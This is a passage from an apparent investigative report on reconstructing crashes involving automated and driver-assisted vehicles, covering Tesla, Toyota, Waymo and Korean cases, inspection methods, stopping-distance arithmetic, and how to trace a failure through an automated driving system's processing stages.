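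With the driver's permission, investigators downloaded the car's video, speed and pedal data. The table is based on the court records as reported by ABC7 Chicago, Reuters, Fox 26 Houston (*Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*) and Electrek (*Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*).

| Stage | Steering | Accelerator | Brake pedal |
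|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deliveries | FSD, without incident | FSD | Not reported |
| Stop sign shortly before the crash | FSD, by Electrek's account | Driver presses; the car rolls through | Not pressed |
| Planned left turn | FSD signals and starts to steer left, then the wheel turns right | Driver presses again | Not pressed |
| Final seconds | The car runs straight at the house | Reaches 100 percent; 73 mph | Not pressed |

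Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from a floor mat, Electrek reported. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1. In mid-July he was still in jail on a $150,000 bond, and his next court date was August 10, according to Covering Katy News.

The NTSB's preliminary finding of July 15, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), matches Tesla's account of the override, the full accelerator press and the speed above 70 mph. It also states that the driver had engaged FSD. The finding is therefore consistent with both the driver's claim that FSD was on and Tesla's claim that he overrode it. In news reports, Campbell wrote that the acceleration had disabled FSD, and the headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's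 living room* (2026) said that a human was steering, but the NTSB has not made either finding.

It is still unclear whether the driver turned the wheel to the right or FSD did, because it aborted a turn that the car was now taking too fast. The steering sensor's readings should settle this, but nobody has published them.

The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its pedal reading came from the car's own data. Covering Katy News nevertheless described the board's finding as independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. Security footage confirms the car's path and can be used to check its speed, but it cannot show the driver's foot. Lawyers for Avila's family told Fox 26 Houston that they intend to obtain the crash data and analyze it themselves.

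The records also do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Prosecutors point to his earlier searches for phrases such as "Tesla fsd too timid" as evidence that he meant to override the car's speed. The searches are consistent with him pressing the pedal at the stop sign, but impatience with a slow car is a weak explanation for driving at a house at 73 mph. Electrek thinks he panicked and hit the wrong pedal. He says he lost consciousness, which is possible because an ordinary faint can leave no trace in later tests. The reason matters to the criminal case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, which is more than an honest mistake.

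The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its investigators can still ask what the driver monitoring recorded, whether AEB was available, and whether the car, heading toward a house, should have recognized a fully pressed accelerator as a mistake.

### Testing a claim of unintended acceleration

In pedal misapplication, a driver who means to brake presses the accelerator instead, feels the car surge, and may press harder. The driver can honestly but mistakenly report that the car accelerated during braking. Investigators need physical evidence to distinguish this error from a fault in the car.

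NHTSA looked for a fault that could cause sudden acceleration in Teslas after a petitioner collected 232 complaints of it. It reviewed 217 crashes and had EDR data, logs or video for 118 of them. In 97 percent of the sudden-acceleration crashes with data, the accelerator pedal position reached at least 85 percent. There was no braking in 90 percent of these crashes, and in the rest braking began less than a second before impact. NHTSA found no case in which the motor drove the car forward without the accelerator being pressed, and concluded that the drivers had used the wrong pedal.

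Almost all of these crashes occurred within three seconds of the surge, mostly in parking lots and driveways. Accounts of the Katy crash suggest a longer event, so it doesn't fit this pattern well. NHTSA's finding is also limited because the agency had no data for 99 of the crashes. It set aside another case, in which a Tesla moved unexpectedly at a red light with its cruise control on, as unrelated. The finding is evidence about pedals, motors and brakes, and provides little evidence about mistakes by the automation.

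The Teslas that NHTSA examined have two sensors on the accelerator pedal, with separate power and ground connections. The second sensor's signal rises half as steeply as the first's. For example, if pressing the pedal halfway added 2 volts to the first signal and 1 volt to the second, a stray half volt on both would make the increases 2.5 and 1.5 volts, which are no longer two to one. A separate processor checks for this kind of mismatch and cuts the motor's torque, or turning force, if it finds one. Investigators should ask for both signals, because a single pedal percentage would not show a mismatch.

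Investigators should also trace where each record got its pedal reading. In these Teslas, the drive unit sends the reading over the car's internal network to both the log and the EDR. If the two agree, both probably copied the number correctly, but it could still be wrong at its source. How the motor and the car responded is a better check.

Investigators compare the accelerator pedal reading with motor torque or, in a gasoline car, with throttle opening and engine speed. A surge in torque without a pedal press suggests that the car caused it, not the driver. Investigators can also test the brakes, which work independently of the motor in these Teslas. If the driver presses the brake while already pressing the accelerator, the software cuts motor torque to zero. If the driver brakes first and then presses the accelerator too, the software limits the torque, and 85 to 170 newtons (19 to 38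 pounds) of force on the brake pedal should hold the car still. So a driver who says the car accelerated while he was braking hard is describing at least two failures, and a brake inspection can check for one of them.

Street video of the brake lights can help show whether the driver was braking. If the lights stayed dark and the inspector finds that they work, the driver was probably not braking. Lit brake lights are weaker evidence that the driver pressed the pedal, because automatic emergency braking can also turn them on, as can regenerative braking in an electric car.

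**Mats, pedals and shoes.** The inspector photographs the floor mat before anyone moves it, checks whether it can catch the accelerator, and presses the pedal to see whether it returns freely. Marks on the pedals and shoe soles can show which pedal the driver's foot was on at impact.

A car stores a fault code only when its software detects a problem, so the absence of codes doesn't rule out a fault that the software missed. The crash itself can also trigger a code. NHTSA found one pedal fault that the driver had apparently caused by pressing hard on the pedal during the collision. The car cut motor torque within 0.04 seconds of detecting that fault.

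**Speed and outside video.** A car that accelerates from 30 to 70 mph (13.4 to 31.3 m/s) at a steady 5 m/s² needs:

(31.3 − 13.4) / 5 ≈ 3.6 seconds

At an average speed of about 22.4 m/s, the car covers about 80 meters in about 3.6 seconds. If the logged acceleration is correct, footage from a street camera should show the car covering that distance in about that time. A large difference means that the log, the camera's frame rate or the measured distance is wrong.

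The same arithmetic applies to Katy, where the accounts differ slightly. Fox 26 Houston reported that the accelerator reached 100 percent within six seconds, while Electrek reported that the driver held it down for about six seconds. If the car entered the turn at 15 mph, reaching 73 mph six seconds later would take an average acceleration of 4.3 m/s² over about 118 meters. An electric car can accelerate that fast, so the figures are plausible, and investigators can check whether that distance fits the street.

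One crash in NHTSA's review shows why investigators need several records. In May 2019, a Model 3 hit the stone front of its owner's house. She said the car was stopped, waiting for the garage door to open, when it shot forward. Video from the car's front camera showed that it never stopped and that the garage doors stayed closed. The log showed the accelerator going from 0 to 88 percent in about a second, followed by late braking.

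The EDR, however, had not recorded the braking. The software that produced its report had also reversed the sign of the acceleration, so the car appeared to slow down while it was speeding up. Ronald Belt, an engineer, used the reversed figures to theorize that a faulty switch had made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. The same report showed the car's speed and motor speed rising, which should have exposed the error. Tesla later corrected the software.

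Even when a pedal error is proven, the car's design may have encouraged it. A petitioner argued that Teslas encourage such errors because drivers can slow the car just by lifting off the accelerator and so get out of the habit of braking. NHTSA rejected the argument in March 2026. Its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) notes that this "one-pedal driving" is common in electric cars and that only a handful of collisions might fit the claim. The petition was not about automation, but investigators in Katy could ask a similar question about FSD, since Electrek argues that FSD teaches drivers to keep a foot ready on the accelerator.

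### Toyota and the fault that leaves no trace

The Toyota investigations examined the software more closely. After many complaints of sudden acceleration, Congress asked for a study of the electronic throttle, which controls the engine's air supply using a signal from the pedal, and NHTSA brought in NASA engineers. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* examined the throttle and pedal controls and the faults that might make them fail. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) added the agency's own analysis of complaints, warranty data and crashes.

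Work Truck (2011) reported that a ten-month study of Toyotas found no electronic flaw capable of opening the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. The known causes, sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedals, were mechanical. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." But NASA's engineers cautioned that failing to find a fault in such a complex system did not prove that there was none.

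The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies objected that the study covered few vehicles and components, relied heavily on Toyota and its experts, and kept much of its evidence secret. It also argued that NASA had identified electronic failures that could cause unwanted acceleration. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering research into pedal placement and rules to require brake override and event data recorders.

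The software came up again in *Bookout v. Toyota*, which an Oklahoma jury decided in October 2013. Jean Bookout said the 2005 Camry she was driving would not slow down as she left a highway in 2007. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed pedal misapplication. The plaintiffs pointed to long skid marks as a sign that Bookout had been trying to stop.

Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code for far longer than NASA had. He testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the software's tasks, the small programs that share the processor. If the task that set the throttle angle stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the software meant to catch such failures might not detect it. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the Camry's memory was protected against this kind of corruption.

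Barr's evidence showed that the failure was possible. No record showed that it had happened in Bookout's car, but a software task can stop without leaving a fault code. The jury had to infer the cause from the software, the marks on the road and Bookout's account. It found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict shows that an absence of fault codes may not be enough to rule out a fault in the car, but it did not establish that software had caused other Toyota crashes.

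### Two South Korean cases

In December 2022 a woman in her sixties was driving her 12-year-old grandson through Gangneung in a SsangYong Tivoli when the car sped out of control for about 600 meters and crashed. The boy died. The EDR recorded the accelerator at 100 percent and the brake off for the last five seconds. South Korea's National Forensic Service found no mechanical fault in the brakes and concluded that she had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Police still declined to send her case to prosecutors because they did not consider the forensic report enough proof of negligence.

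The family sued the manufacturer, now called KG Mobility, and challenged the recorder's data. They argued that the EDR gets its pedal reading from the car's electronics, so a fault there could be recorded as a press by the driver. They also argued that the car accelerated far too little for a fully pressed accelerator, since its speed rose only from 110 to 116 km/h during the five seconds, an average of 0.33 m/s². In a 2024 re-enactment, a car of the same model gained more speed, but the company objected that the test did not reproduce the conditions of the crash.

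The speed comparison is a reasonable test, but a slope, damage from an earlier collision or the wrong gear could also reduce the acceleration. In May 2025 a court in Gangneung accepted the recorder data, found that the driver had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake, and dismissed the claim. The family appealed.

The second case had more evidence from outside the recorder. On July 1, 2024, a 68-year-old man drove a Genesis G80 out of a hotel near Seoul City Hall, went the wrong way down a one-way street and hit people on the sidewalk, killing nine. He said the brake pedal had been stiff and had not worked. The EDR recorded him pressing the accelerator, at times almost fully, and not the brake. Street cameras showed the brake lights off as the car sped up, and a mark on the sole of his right shoe matched the accelerator pedal.

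His defense also had to explain the brake lights and the shoe, which are evidence independent of the EDR. A trial court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison in February 2025. That August, an appeal court cut the sentence to five years because it treated the deaths as the result of a single act, but it did not change the finding about the pedals. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentence in December 2025.

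### Inspecting the brakes, tires, steering and lights

A mechanical fault can look like a software failure because in both cases the car does not do what the situation required. The control timeline helps to distinguish them. If the software requested hard braking and the car barely slowed, the perception stack may have worked correctly.

| What the records show | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing requested braking | The driver, the perception stack or the planning software |
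| A braking request, but little brake pressure | A fluid leak, air in the lines, or a failed pump or brake controller |
| Normal pressure and freely turning wheels, but weak slowing | Worn, oily or overheated pads and discs |
| Normal pressure and locking wheels, but weak slowing | The tires or a slippery road |

These comparisons are more complicated in an electric car, where the motor does some of the braking. The inspector has to add the deceleration requested from the motor to that requested from the brakes.

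The inspector measures the brake pads and discs at each wheel, checks the fluid and looks for leaks. The inspector also checks the tires' tread, pressure and age, judges whether any tire damage came before the crash, and compares non-standard tires or brakes with the factory parts. For the steering, the inspector looks for loose or broken joints and tests the power-assist motor if the damage allows. A soft tire or a bent steering part can pull the car to one side while the software is steering straight, which may look like poor lane-keeping in the log.

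A dead or badly aimed headlight can also be mistaken for a software fault, because the camera may detect a pedestrian late even though the software is working as designed. A hard impact often stretches a hot filament, which shows that the bulb was lit at the time of impact, but LEDs leave no such sign.

The crossover's worn brake pads did not change the speed at which it hit the woman, because its timeline shows no braking request and no press of the brake pedal before the impact. The pads would become relevant if investigators found that the driver or the feature should have braked before the impact, because the stopping distance would then have depended on them. From 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car that slows at 8 m/s² stops in about 15 meters, but it needs about 31 meters if worn pads halve the braking force.

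## Reconstructing the strike from outside evidence and asking whether it could have been avoided

Whether the crossover's driver or its software should have braked depends on how far away the car was when the woman came into view, how fast it was going and how much road it needed to stop. The car's log may contain all of this, but investigators should also work it out from outside evidence, which does not pass through the car's perception stack, so that they can check the log.

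### Speed, position and timing

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking starts plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and good brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², the crossover needs about 23.4 + 15.2 = 38.6 meters to stop. The second term grows with the square of the speed, so a difference of a few miles per hour can determine whether a car stops in time.

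The errors below are rough figures for good conditions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Rough error |
|---|---|---|
| Street or school video | Speed, position and timing | 5 percent of speed at 30 frames per second, 16 percent at 10 |
| Laser scan | Position of anything still at the scene | A centimeter or two |
| Tire marks | Speed lost while skidding | 7 or 8 percent |
| Throw distance | Speed at impact | 10 percent, more if the impact was off-center |
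| Vehicle damage | Which part of the car hit the person | A few centimeters for position; 10 mph or more for speed |
| Injuries | Which way the person was facing, sometimes whether the car was braking | Too wide to give a useful speed |
| Sightline test | When the person came into view | About 0.2 seconds for each 30 cm of error in the person's path |
| Lighting test | Whether a driver could have seen the person | Hard to quantify; weather, clothing and eyesight all matter |

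Video is usually the best of these. The investigator picks two fixed points that the car passes, measures the distance between them at the scene and counts the frames the car takes to cover it. At 35 mph the crossover covers 10 meters in 0.64 seconds, or about 19 frames at 30 frames per second. Miscounting by one frame changes the calculated speed by about 5 percent. At 10 frames per second, the same stretch takes only about six frames, and the same mistake changes the calculated speed by about 16 percent. Security cameras may also drop frames or save them at uneven intervals, so the investigator should film a stopwatch with the same camera to check its timing.

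A laser scanner records the shape of the street as millions of measured points. An investigator can overlay a video frame on the scan to work out where the car and the pedestrian were in that frame. The scan cannot include a delivery van that drove away before the scan was made, so the van's position has to come from video, photographs or witnesses.

If a car skids to a stop, its speed at the start of the skid was v = √(2as), where a is the deceleration and s is the length of the skid. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a 20-meter skid means the car was going about 37 mph. If the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the range is 34 to 40 mph. Modern antilock brakes often leave faint marks or none, so a lack of skid marks is weak evidence that the car didn't brake. A scuff from the pedestrian's shoe can be more useful than a skid mark because it shows where the impact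 happened.

Throw distance is how far the person travelled from the point of impact to where they came to rest. A formula that John Searle published in the 1980s gives a lower and an upper limit for the speed at which the person left the car:

√(2μgs / (1 + μ²)) ≤ v ≤ √(2μgs)

In this formula, s is the throw distance, g is gravity and μ is the friction between the body and the road. For a throw of 15 meters and a friction of 0.7, the limits on the body's speed are 26 and 32 mph. The car may have been going somewhat faster, because a body does not always reach the car's full speed. The formula can give the wrong speed if the car only clipped the person, carried them on the hood, or left them where another vehicle hit them.

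Damage and injuries are better evidence of the pedestrian's position than of the car's speed. A dent, or a smear in the dirt on the car, shows how far across its front the pedestrian had got. Hard braking lowers a car's nose, so a leg fracture below the bumper's normal height suggests that the car was braking. The crossover's owner had lowered its suspension, so an investigator who used the factory bumper height could wrongly conclude that it was braking. Injury severity is weak evidence of speed, since people have died in strikes at under 25 mph and survived strikes at over 40.

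To reconstruct the sightlines, investigators park a similar van where the first one stood and have someone of the woman's height walk out from behind it. They repeat the walk to check the view from the driver's eye position and from each of the car's sensors, since these views may have differed. If they misplace her path by 30 cm, they misjudge the moment she appeared by about 0.2 seconds, in which the crossover travels 3 meters. A lighting test needs the same hour, weather and streetlights. It also needs human observers, because video can make a scene look darker than it was, as it did in Tempe.

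### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

A Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, and investigators had outside video of the strike. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is based partly on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras.

At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather on a dry road, the car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside and drove north at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, went toward its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked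 to the curb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The pedestrian came from the car's left and its right side hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 meters) before that point.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds two figures that the NTSB has not published. Waymo said that its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this comparison is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

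A simple calculation can still show what the claim depends on. The calculation is this report's, not Waymo's or the NTSB's. It takes Waymo's speeds as correct, treats "under 6" as 6, and assumes steady braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

- Slowing from 17 to 6 mph: (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 meters
- Slowing from 17 to 14 mph: (7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 1.3 meters

The car therefore started braking about 2.3 meters earlier than Waymo's simulated human would have. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds, so the claimed advantage comes entirely from braking about 0.3 seconds sooner.

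Now suppose the car had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had started braking at the same point:

- Stopping from 15 mph: 6.71² / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.2 meters

It would have stopped about 0.4 meters short of the child.

This last result holds at any steady deceleration, not only 7 m/s². Braking distance is the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, divided by twice the deceleration. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. The car therefore stops in time from 15 mph, and the deceleration affects only the size of the gap between it and the child. Because 17² − 15² = 8², the result holds as long as the real car hit the child at less than 8 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but that would widen the gap, because a slower car covers less ground in that moment.

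None of this shows that the car broke a speed limit. On these figures, it began braking roughly 8.6 meters past the end of the 15-mph zone, and it could have sped up gently from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, at about 0.7 m/s². The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the zone.

The school's video may help check Waymo's contact speed. At 6 mph a car moves only 9 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, so its speed is hard to read directly from the images. The distance from contact to the final stop is easier to measure. A car that keeps braking at 7 m/s² stops about half a meter after contact if it hits at 6 mph, and 2.8 meters after contact if it hits at 14 mph. The NTSB's description of the car stopping "almost immediately" fits the lower speed, although the agency has given no distance.

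Both federal investigations still appear to be open. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account on March 3. NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story published on November 9, mentioned that evaluation but did not report that it had closed.

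NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near an elementary school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. This is a different question from the one Waymo answered. NHTSA also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, and what the car did after the impact.

### Choosing the driver to compare with

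Waymo's 14 mph figure comes from a reference-driver model, which simulates a human driver as a benchmark. Waymo does not name the model in its blog post, but the one it has published for this purpose is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses NIEON. All six authors work for Waymo, so the company builds the benchmark for its own cars and decides how strict it is.

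The model's response time depends on how quickly a danger becomes clear:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising evidence to the point where the evidence is complete. The simulated driver takes longer to respond when the ramp-up is longer, so it reacts more slowly to a car ahead drifting slowly out of its lane than to a child running out. Waymo fitted the formula to data from people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Lowering the formula's intercept makes the benchmark harder to beat, and Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

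Once the simulated driver responds, it brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Waymo also simulates swerving left and swerving right and counts the best of the three outcomes, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

This is a demanding test of reactions. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human population drives this well, because everyone looks away from the road at times. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Real drivers are also less consistent than driver models. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which compares another driver model with people in a simulator,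 reports that in one scenario about 10 percent of the participants collided without any noticeable reaction.

But the result depends on when the response time starts. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), which builds on the same idea of surprise, points out that real conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure a response. In Santa Monica, that moment could be when part of the girl became visible between the two vehicles, or when she moved into the open lane. The two could easily be 0.3 seconds apart, which is as large as the advantage Waymo claims. Anyone checking the 14 mph figure would need to know which moment Waymo chose and whether it came from the car's own sensors.

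A bigger limitation is that Waymo uses NIEON to test how a car responds to another party's surprising act, starting when the conflict is already under way. Waymo's claim concerns an attentive driver "in this same situation", which presumably includes the speed of 17 mph. The result therefore doesn't assess the car's whole approach to the school. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge the method's scope and describe it as one of many that Waymo uses.

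The table uses the same assumptions as before. "Later" means that braking starts 0.3 seconds after the Waymo would have started braking, which is the delay Waymo's comparison implies for a human.

| Approach speed | Start of braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Same point as the Waymo | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| 17 mph | Later | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Same point as the Waymo | Stops 0.4 meters short |
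| 15 mph | Later | Hits the child at about 11 mph |
| 11 mph | Later | Stops 0.4 meters short |

The Waymo did better than a human driving at 17 mph would have, but worse than a human who approached at 11 mph because cars were queuing outside a school, even though that human reacts more slowly than the Waymo. The calculation keeps the child in the same place. If anything, this understates how well the slower drivers would do, since she was running and had nearly cleared the front of the car.

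The best-known official benchmark has a similar gap. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires that an activated system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation determines which collisions are preventable from the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver", which engineers often call the careful and competent driver. National governments negotiated the regulation at the UN, and the driver model came largely from Japanese research. The model allows 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking begins.

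That regulation covers motorways, and its original version applied only below 60 km/h with no lane changes. Its driver models cover three types of conflict between vehicles. Applying them to a child on a city street would extend them well beyond their purpose. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that even on a motorway, the outcome can depend on which numbers the tester uses to describe a scenario, the driver model and the pass criteria.

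Other models do include caution. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), the Fuzzy Safety Model anticipates an emergency and slows gently early on to avoid braking harshly later. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated testing concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the overall quality of the driving.

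A fair judgment of the approach speed has to compare it with a cautious speed chosen without the hindsight that someone was about to appear. Any car could avoid almost any pedestrian by going slowly enough, and 11 mph looks sensible once everyone knows where the child was, but thousands of careful parents probably drive past school queues at 17 mph.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows one way to do this, using a simulated expert driver that slows down before areas where something blocks its view. Each scene comes in two versions, one with a hidden pedestrian and a matching control without one. The expert drives identically in both until the pedestrian emerges, so its caution cannot come from knowing the outcome. In a real case, investigators could take the cautious speed from the posted limits, the company's own rules for school zones,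 or measurements of how fast other drivers pass the same queue on other mornings. They should then report both comparisons, for the vehicle's reaction and for its approach.

### What the pedestrian and the bystanders did

A pedestrian's act can be a but-for cause of a strike without being careless. If the girl in Santa Monica had stayed in her car, the Waymo would not have hit her, but that is little help in judging how anyone should have driven. An investigator needs to establish what was visible from the vehicle, when the act became predictable, and whether a cautious approach would have allowed for it.

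Investigators have to judge visibility from the vehicle's position. A school camera might show a car door opening and a child stepping out several seconds before she enters the road, while the Suburban hides all of this from an approaching car. The video may make the danger seem obvious, but investigators can correct for this by using the scan to work out which parts of her path were in view of the robotaxi's sensors.

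A hazard can also be predictable before it is visible. Children get out of cars in a school drop-off queue, even though nobody could have known that this girl would run out at that moment. The kind of queue therefore matters. NHTSA's opening document describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account has her crossing between vehicles waiting at a stop sign. Unlike an ordinary line of traffic, a double-parked vehicle adds a bystander who may have broken a rule and blocked the view.

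For the crossover, suppose the sightline test shows the woman walking 2 meters, at 1.5 m/s, from the edge of the van to the point of impact. She was then in view for about 1.3 seconds, and the car was 21 meters away when she appeared. At 35 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react could not have braked before hitting her. A system that started braking after half a second would still have hit her, but at under 14 mph. At 25 mph, from the same distance, that system would have stopped with more than 7 meters to spare. On those figures, the strike would have three but-for causes: her decision to step out, the van driver's decision to park in the bicycle lane, and the crossover's speed.

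Investigators also need to be careful about relying on the crash descriptions that NHTSA collects, because operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify thousands of these descriptions. Among the crashes that could be checked against the contact points recorded in the reports, those points showed the automated vehicle as the striking party in 26, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to use only the contact points. A hurried human reader might make the same mistake on reading that the pedestrian "made contact" with the car.

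#### Vallejo, October 2026

The available evidence leaves nearly all of these questions open for a death on a California freeway. At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, 2026, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, from the right shoulder toward the center divide. The 26-year-old driver stayed at the scene and told police that FSD was on, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). The California Highway Patrol reviewed the Tesla's dashcam video and reported that the car braked and steered left but still hit the man with its right front. At least one other vehicle then hit him, and its driver did not stop.

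The police put the Tesla's speed at 70 mph. Barmann gives this as the speed at impact, while 凤凰网's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on American coverage, gives it as the speed before braking. The two speeds could differ greatly, and the dashcam video should show which account is right. The video cannot show whether FSD, AEB or the driver applied the brakes. 凤凰网 reported in early November that the police had not released any findings from the vehicle's data or determined who was at fault. They had not cited the driver, but prosecutors could still bring charges.

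The man was walking across a freeway in the dark, where drivers do not expect pedestrians. That makes his crossing harder to call predictable, but he may have been visible for long enough for a car to stop. The Tesla was in the second lane, and California numbers its lanes from the center divide, so he had probably crossed at least one lane before reaching it. Crossing one 3.7-meter lane at a walking pace of 1.3 m/s takes about 2.8 seconds, and a car at 70 mph covers 89 meters in that time. A system that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 86 meters to stop from that speed, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard needs about 117.

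The software's margin is so small that the lighting could determine whether the strike was avoidable. Low-beam headlights may not reveal a person in dark clothes 89 meters away. The software would also have had less time if he was running and more if he crossed two lanes. Investigators would need a night test at the site, his clothing, and his walking speed from the video. They would also need the autopsy to distinguish the injuries caused by each impact, and they could not rely on throw distance because the second vehicle may have moved him. A similar problem arose in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, where a human driver hit the pedestrian first and fled.

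#### The e-Palette in Tokyo, August 2021

One person's act seems to have been the main cause in Vallejo, but in a strike at the Tokyo Paralympics, several people each relied on somebody else to prevent the collision. On August 26, 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, an automated shuttle bus, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo athlete with impaired vision, at a pedestrian crossing in the athletes' village. The shuttle was turning right very slowly at a junction without traffic signals. Kitazono's injuries kept him out of his event.

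By Toyota's account, the shuttle had stopped at the junction, and the operator on board checked the surroundings before setting it moving again. Its sensors then detected Kitazono and triggered the brakes, and the operator applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle touched him before it stopped. Japanese media reported that the operator had seen someone there and expected the person to notice the bus and stop. Guides were on duty at the junction to manage pedestrians and vehicles but could not adequately watch every direction at once.

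A pedestrian who could not see the bus was predictable in a village full of Paralympic athletes, so the operator's expectation was less reasonable there than it might have been on an ordinary street. Kitazono was using a crossing, and he contributed to the collision only by being there. The automatic braking worked but came too late. Investigators who asked only whether the sensors detected him would have missed the earlier decision to move off. Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides could not keep the junction safe by acting separately. When the service resumed, each shuttle had a second safety attendant, and there were more guides at the crossings.

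## Locating the failure inside the automated system

Investigators use outside evidence to reconstruct where the person was at each moment and when the car's sensors could first have detected them. To find a failure inside the software, they compare the system log with that reconstruction and look for the first stage of processing where the two differ. They then have to test whether the difference led to the strike, because driving software makes many errors that harm nobody.

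### Working down the chain

Investigators start by putting the log and the reconstruction on one clock and one map. They should take the moment of impact from outside evidence or the car's motion sensors, because the software can misread the collision itself, as a Cruise robotaxi's did in San Francisco in 2023. Then they work through these questions in order:

| Question | Evidence from the vehicle | What to compare it with |
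|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors pick up the person? | Raw camera images, radar returns, lidar points | Sightline and lighting tests |
| Did the software detect an object there? | List of detected objects, with confidence scores | The person's position in street video |
| Did it classify the object correctly? | The label at each moment | Video and witnesses |
| Did it track one continuous object? | The object's identification number, speed and heading | The person's path and walking speed |
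| Did it predict the right path? | Predicted positions for the next few seconds | Where the person went |
| Did it plan for the person? | Planned path and speed, and any plans it rejected | The distance the car needed to stop |
| Did it command braking in time? | Braking requests, and any rule or pedal press that blocked them | The control timeline |
| Did the brakes deliver? | Brake pressure and wheel speeds | Brake inspection, and video of the car slowing |

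In the crossover case, the sightline test showed that the woman came into view 1.3 seconds before impact. Suppose the car's object list first includes her at 0.6 seconds. If the raw radar and camera data show her clearly from 1.3 seconds, the detection software was slow. If the radar data show no trace of her, the fault lies in the sensor or in whatever covers it. If the car saved only the object list, the investigator cannot tell which happened and should report both possibilities.

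Investigators should judge each stage of the driving system by the information it received. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for testing automated driving software that follows this rule. Before measuring prediction error, the tool shifts the object's true path by perception's position error. It checks the planned path against the objects as the software perceived them, and the car's movement against the plan. If perception places the pedestrian half a meter too far left, a prediction with the same offset is correct for its input. An investigator who compared every stage with the real street would count the same error several times.

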